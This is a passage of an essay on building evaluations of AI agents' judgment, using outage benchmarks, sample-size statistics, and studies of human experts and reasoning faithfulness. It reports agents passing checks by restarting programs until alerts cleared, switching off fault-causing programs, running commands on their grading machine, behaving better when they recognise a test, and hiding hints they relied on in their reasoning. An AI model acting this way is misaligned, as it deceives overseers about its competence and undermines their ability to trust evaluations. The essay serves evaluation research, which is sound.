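Suppose two agents face the original version. Agent A reads the logs of every program, finds the certificate problem and reloads the certificate at 07:42. Agent B starts a rollback at 07:30, which stalls for ten minutes. Agent B then restarts everything, including the secrets store, which happens to load the new certificate. The failed rollback does little damage because the deployment software keeps the old programs running until their replacements are ready. This invented score sheet gives one point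 for each criterion.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | | |
| Service restored | 07:46 | 07:46 |
| Payments lost | About 1,100 | About 1,100 |
| **Cues** | | |
| Compares the start of the failures with the time of the release | 1 | 0 |
| Notices failures in programs the release didn't change | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the certificate error in the store's log | 1 | 0 |
| **Priorities** | | |
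| Warns customers within five minutes of the alert | 0 | 1 |
| Postpones the 08:00 payment run | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the slow dashboard until later | 1 | 1 |
| **Foresight** | | |
| Sees that a rollback can't work while the store is down | 1 | 0 |
| Checks for a new certificate before trying a repair | 1 | 0 |
| Watches payments recover before closing the incident | 1 | 1 |
| **Cues / priorities / foresight** | **3 / 1 / 3** | **1 / 3 / 1** |

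A test that measured only outcomes or only harm would give both agents the same mark. But Agent B's restart would fail in the version with no new certificate. Agent A was also lucky, because if the repair had taken 15 minutes longer, the payment run would have started while the service was down. Adding the points to get 7 and 5 would hide that the agents have opposite weaknesses.

Agents in SREGym that began with a wrong diagnosis still fixed the fault in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. Some got lucky by matching a symptom to a standard repair without understanding the cause. Others saw that the failure persisted and formed a better explanation, which is good judgment. An evaluator has to read the log to tell the two kinds of repair apart.

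The last foresight criterion also needs careful wording. Fu and colleagues found 1,638 runs in which an agent carried out every step of the reference repair, yet 672 of them failed. In 340 of those failures, the only problem was that the agent declared success before the system recovered. Agents that made further changes after a full repair passed 53% of the time, compared with 70% for those that made none. Harder cases may have prompted more changes, but the scoring should still reward agents for waiting and watching the system rather than changing it further.

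### How existing outage benchmarks compare

Several benchmarks already test agents on outages in live systems. The table draws on Fu and colleagues' comparison and the benchmarks' own papers.

| Benchmark | Size | What counts as a successful repair | Does it grade the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 tasks | Every service is running | Partly |
| ITBench | 42 outage scenarios | The alert clears | Partly |
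| SREGym | 90 problems | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Yes, with a nine-question checklist |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | The system recovers while the fault is still active | Yes, as a separate stage |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | The service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts and the agent changes nothing off limits | No |

Weak checks on repairs can reward bad judgment. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault.

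SREGym's checklist is the closest to the cue scores in the outage example. It covers whether the agent found where the fault began, what it was and how far its effects spread. In one problem, agents blamed a crash on lack of memory, although they had seen that the database was reachable but rejected the program's connection, which pointed to a wrong password. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that had changed the password, then returned to the memory explanation.

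SRE-Marathon comes closest to testing priorities, because about six faults are active at once on average. It separately scores grouping alerts, locating the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. The methods ran on Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger models might do better. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best result on Incident-Arena, 64.3%.

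A builder could save much of the work by using one of these systems as the live environment, but would still have to add the interviews, matched versions and panel.

### Checking that the scores mean something

The first check is whether experienced on-call engineers score higher than new ones. Both groups should have the same tools, documents and time, and should answer factual questions afterwards. If the experienced engineers score higher only because they know more about certificates, the test measures knowledge. They should also be better at changing their response between the original and the faulty release if the test measures judgment.

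If the gap between the groups is $d$ standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For a large gap of 0.8, that is 25 experts and 25 novices. It is a lot of engineers, but they don't all have to attempt every scenario.

Human results are also useful for comparison with agents' results. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark of database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated method 17.9%. This shows that people can do such tasks, but not that the tasks distinguish good administrators from average ones.

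The second check is whether repeated runs and close variants give similar results, since a single good run may be luck. An evaluator could run the original and reworded versions ten times each. If the agent chooses the right repair in nine runs of the original but only five of the reworded version, the wording is probably affecting its decisions. However, choosing different repairs for the original and the faulty release is a good sign, because the right repair is different.

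The third check is whether the scores predict performance in use. A company could let several agents read its real alerts and write down what they would do, without letting them act. Once the cause of each incident was known, engineers who hadn't seen the test scores would rate those plans. The judgment scores should predict the ratings better than a simple pass rate does, or the extra work of scoring judgment isn't worthwhile.

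Few companies could compare enough agents to be sure that test scores track ratings. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.6 between the two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be zero. A realistic test can also predict poorly, as in-basket exercises do for managers. Clark and colleagues treat a high SREGym score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that giving an agent access to a live system is safe.

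### How much evidence 200 cases contain

Suppose the builder eventually has 40 scenarios with five versions each. That makes 200 cases, but they aren't independent. An agent that understands certificates will tend to do well on all five versions of this outage. If $k$ is the number of scenarios, $m$ the number of versions of each, and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a scenario, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

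$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{40 \times 5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 67$$

For an agent that passes half the cases, the 95% margin of error is therefore about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for 200 independent cases. Writing more versions of each scenario helps little, because even with an unlimited number, 40 scenarios would be equivalent to at most 40/0.5 = 80 independent cases. But 100 scenarios with two versions each would be equivalent to 133.

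In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues compared the lowest and highest reasoning settings of eight models, with 480 runs at each setting. The highest setting raised the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval was wide (−4.8 to 13.8) because all the runs came from the same 20 tasks.

The same correlation helps when an evaluator compares versions, because the shared difficulty of a scenario cancels out. With pass rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two versions across 40 scenarios is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 11.2 if each version came from a different set of 40 scenarios. Using five versions of each scenario is therefore a poor way to estimate an agent's overall pass rate but a good way to find out which cues affect its decisions.

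The best balance also depends on cost. If a new scenario costs $C$ and each version of it costs $c$, the most precise overall score for a fixed budget comes from about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

versions per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, five versions make sense if a new scenario costs 25 times as much as a version. If it costs four times as much, two are enough.

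### Cost, leaks and agents that recognise a test

Engineers' time would probably cost far more than running the agents. In Incident-Arena, an average run cost $2.00 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $3.28 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, running all 200 cases three times would cost between $1,200 and $2,000 per agent. If each scenario needs three two-hour interviews and an hour from each of 12 panel members, 40 scenarios would take 720 hours, or $72,000 at $100 an hour, before anyone built the systems. The builder can reduce these costs by reusing one payment system for many faults and giving each panel member only some of the scenarios.

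The evaluation becomes less useful if the answers leak. GoCardless published its account years ago, so a model may have learned it in training. Changing names and times helps. The version with no new certificate also helps reveal memorization, because an agent that remembers the published repair will try to reload a certificate that isn't there. The builder should also keep some scenarios private, base some on unpublished incidents, and check whether agents do much worse on those.

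Answers can also leak during the test. Clark and colleagues found that agents in AIOpsLab and ITBench could locate the programs that caused the faults and switch them off. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent ran its own commands on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues now hide the grading material and block websites where the agent could find the applications' code.

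An agent may behave better if it realises it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To make their own tasks look less like tests, they write short, plain instructions without the formatting typical of AI-written text. An evaluator can also ask copies of the agent after each run how likely they think it was a test, then check whether the agent behaved differently in the runs that seemed most real.

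An agent may not treat a realistic test as real, and even if it does, it may not act carefully. In September 2026 Anthropic described editing a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Comparing agents' behaviour in the test with the plans they write for real alerts is therefore a better check than asking whether they recognised the test.

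## Is research on human experts a sound basis for testing machines?

The cues and answer key in the outage test come from engineers, and its score sheet covers skills that researchers described in fire commanders. But an AI agent has never fought a fire or been on call. It can also compare fifty repairs in the time a person takes to think of two, so a test built around human strengths and weaknesses might measure the wrong things.

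### What belongs to the situation and what belongs to people

The case for using this research is that Orasanu and Connolly's eight features describe settings rather than the people in them. A robot can't see a fire hidden in the basement any more than a firefighter can. A machine handling the customer complaints starts without knowing their cause, just as a person would, and even perfect memory won't help if it hasn't opened the release log.

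Machines also have limits. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) points out that language models have to trade accuracy against time, computing power and cost, much as Simon thought people trade accuracy against effort. Human shortcuts may also suit the world, not just the human brain. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) tests whether people's decisions come close to ideal inference for the kinds of problem they naturally meet. If they do, some of their shortcuts should help a machine with the same problems.

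The argument against is that commanders may consider one option at a time only because they have little time and can't hold many options in mind. A model can produce in seconds the thirty ratings that would have delayed a commander, and simple formulas have often beaten experts at forecasting. A test that rewarded an agent for going with its first idea could be rewarding a habit that only compensates for human limits.

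This is a good reason not to reward acting without comparing options, but most of the research still applies. Comparing options faster doesn't help a model that is wrong about where the fire is, and commanders deliberated more often about questions like that than about what to do.

### Five models and 360 people

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with five models on three standard psychological tasks. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and 120 people attempted each task.

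| Task | What the player does | Models against people | Difference in process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task (uncertainty) | Draws 80 cards from four decks and learns which ones pay in the long run | All five did better | Models learned faster and favoured one of the two good decks, while people used both about equally |
| Cambridge Gambling Task (risk) | Sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour hides a coin and places a bet | Three did better, GPT-4o did about the same and Gemini did worse | People bet more as the odds improved, while models changed their bets much less |
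| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task (set-shifting) | Sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice | Four did better and DeepSeek did about the same | Most models' errors came mainly from using the old rule, while people made more random ones |

The last difference involves an error that even a perfect player would make after each rule change, because a player can discover the change only by trying the old rule and failing. The error is therefore not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

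The betting results show how much depends on the goal. Li and colleagues compare players with a strategy of always betting 95% of the current score on the likelier colour, which gives the highest average score. One wrong guess then costs nearly everything. For someone who wants steady growth over many even-money bets, the best share to stake at a probability $p$ of winning is

$$f = 2p - 1$$

That is 20% when six in ten boxes are the more common colour and 80% when nine are. People roughly followed this pattern, betting about 25% when the odds were close and more as the odds improved. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds. They scored more points than people did, but an adviser who bet a client's savings this way would be showing terrible judgment.

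These tasks can show whether a model learns from feedback and changes course when a rule stops working. Both skills are useful in messy situations, and the tasks isolate them more cleanly than a real job does. But the player always knows the options, gets a result after every choice and has a score to maximise. In Simon's terms, the experimenters have done most of the structuring. Li and colleagues say that models tend to do well where goals and outcomes are clearly defined.

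The people were also mostly students, with an average age of 19, playing unfamiliar games. The models received a record of their earlier choices and results in every round, while people apparently had to remember theirs. The study is good evidence that models can do well without deciding as people do, but it doesn't compare models with experts or test whether models would notice that a decision was needed.

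### Asking models to reason like experts

If the procedures that researchers described in human experts suit messy problems in general, models might do better when told to follow them. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested this with ten ChatGPT models and 45 real cases from a website where people ask doctors for advice. In one case, a person had felt pain near the chest while lying down at night. The pain had gone away, and they wanted to know whether to see a doctor.

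The models chose between emergency care, an ordinary medical appointment ("nonemergency" care) and self-care at home. Two physicians agreed on the right answers. A plain prompt asked only for the choice. A recognition-primed prompt asked the model to match the case to a typical one, recall the usual decision and simulate carrying it out. A data-frame prompt asked it to form an explanation, look for details that didn't fit and consider other explanations. Each model answered each case ten times with each prompt, for 13,500 answers in all.

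| Prompt | All 45 cases | 13 self-care cases | 30 nonemergency cases | 2 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.3% | 13.4% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Recognition-primed | 67.6% | 29.8% | 82.0% | 99% |
| Data-frame | 66.7% | 24.6% | 82.8% | 98% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but an adviser that answered "nonemergency" every time would also have scored 66.7%. With the plain prompt, several models almost never told patients in the self-care cases to stay at home. Across the three prompts, 88% of all errors were recommendations of more urgent care than the patient needed.

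The models may have become better at telling which patients needed a doctor, or just more willing to send people home. With the recognition-primed prompt, seven of the ten models became less accurate on nonemergency cases, but a rise of 13 percentage points by GPT-4.1 mini offset most of their losses. The steady average for these cases is therefore weaker evidence of better judgment than it seems.

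GPT-4.1 shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Its accuracy on self-care cases rose from 0% to 43.8% with the recognition-primed prompt, while its accuracy on nonemergency cases fell from 90% to 83.3%. Suppose that self-care advice is a hit when the patient could stay at home and a false alarm when the patient needed an appointment. GPT-4.1 then had 43.8% hits and at most 16.7% false alarms, so its sensitivity was

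$$d' \ge z(0.438) - z(0.167) = 0.81$$

The model could therefore distinguish the two groups to some extent. But it had no hits with the plain prompt, so we can't know from those answers whether it already had this ability and was too cautious to use it. A shift in threshold certainly accounts for part of the gain, and better judgment may account for some of it too. To find out, researchers could ask the model for the probability that each patient is safe at home, then check whether the new prompts separate the groups better at the same false-alarm rate.

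The shift might still be worthwhile, since needless appointments waste time and money. But two emergency cases are far too few to show it is safe, as Kopka and Feufel acknowledge. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong advice in four of its 20 emergency runs with the data-frame prompt.

Kopka and Feufel argue that extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains, because models that already reason before answering also improved. That is a fair point, but they didn't test an equally long prompt with a different method, or one that only reminded models that self-care was acceptable. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, did not improve and hardly ever recommended self-care with any prompt. The expert procedures may be useful instructions for some models, but these results give an evaluator no reason to require them.

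### Grading the result or the way the agent got there

An evaluator who ignored procedure altogether would miss serious failures. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a customer disputes a bank transaction. Two agents file the same correct dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation and where to send it, as US rules require. The records are identical, so a check of the final result passes both agents.

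Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but reached it while following the required process in only 13.8%. The process standard is strict, because missing one requirement counts as failure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar problem in an existing customer-service benchmark, where 27% to 78% of reported successes involved violations such as misstating company policy.

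Both groups graded what the agent did and what it told the customer, using rules that would also apply to a human employee. Neither group asked whether the agent thought like an expert. Grading an agent's written reasoning is different, because that reasoning may not describe how the agent reached its answer.

In 2025 Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend heavily on the method, and other researchers have put R1's at 75% or 95%. Newer Claude models use such hints so rarely that the test reveals little about them.

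More recent experiments alter the reasoning itself. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into one step of a correct solution and had the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On easy questions, it usually reached the right answer without relying on the damaged step. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about hard cases, which a test of judgment should contain.

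Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's internal representation of a step instead of the step's text. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, so most of the written steps affected the answer. In a smaller version, the answer changed as predicted 54.8% of the time, falling to 29.7% on the longest problems. The problems were artificial chains of facts to look up, which are much simpler than an outage.

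Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe two similar remarks in one solution to a geometry problem, each suggesting a possible mistake. One made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that graded the steps were poor at identifying the important ones, and training helped much less with correct solutions than with incorrect ones. A grader who gives a point for "notices that something doesn't fit" could easily reward a sentence that had no effect.

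All three studies used small models on problems with definite answers, so their figures may not apply to leading agents. The studies are still reason enough not to base a score on written reasoning alone.

Changing the situation gives better evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code that picks random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b", so the names had misled it. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help another model predict the effects of such changes. Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2, though rerunning a long agent task would cost more. An agent's written reasoning is still useful because it suggests which detail to change.

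### Requiring the functions but not the procedure

A reasonable compromise is to require the functions of noticing, ordering and foreseeing, and let the agent perform them however it likes.

| Function | How a person might do it | How an agent might do it | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Recognises from experience that something is wrong | Searches every log for unusual values | The agent acts differently when the cue changes |
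| Ordering | Deals with the most urgent danger first | Calculates the cost of delaying each job | Its order changes when a deadline moves |
| Foreseeing | Imagines carrying out the plan | Tries the plan in a copy of the system | It avoids the harm while it still can |

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) scores one such function by recording whether a model fetches optional safety evidence before acting. It separately records what the model does once it knows the risk. Claude Opus 4.8 fetched the evidence in about 96% of runs and o3 in about 48%.

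The approach also works for agents that don't write out their reasoning. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) describes a new class of models that choose an action directly and give a probability for each option. An evaluator has no explanations to grade but can still give these models two versions of a case. The probabilities would also help separate sensitivity from threshold, which wasn't possible with Kopka and Feufel's results.

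The compromise is weaker where an agent's abilities remove the need for a function. An agent that can run ten copies of itself may not have to choose which of ten logs to read first, but it still has to set priorities when only one engineer is available to approve its repairs. Similarly, an agent that can safely try a rollback in a copy of the payment system doesn't need to predict the result. It still needs to predict the effects of an action it can't undo, such as emailing every customer. This follows from Simon's point that a problem's structure depends partly on the solver's powers. Test builders should therefore check that what is scarce or irreversible for a person in the scenario is also scarce or irreversible for the agent.

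Research on human experts also can't supply a complete list of the ways AI agents fail. An interview with a fire commander wouldn't lead anyone to expect that a model would misread code because of two variable names, or that o1 would be better at finding a fact after someone scrambled the filenames. Test builders need failures from agents' logs as well as incidents from experts. Their scoring should also allow methods no expert would use, as long as the agent responds correctly when the facts change and follows the rules of the job.
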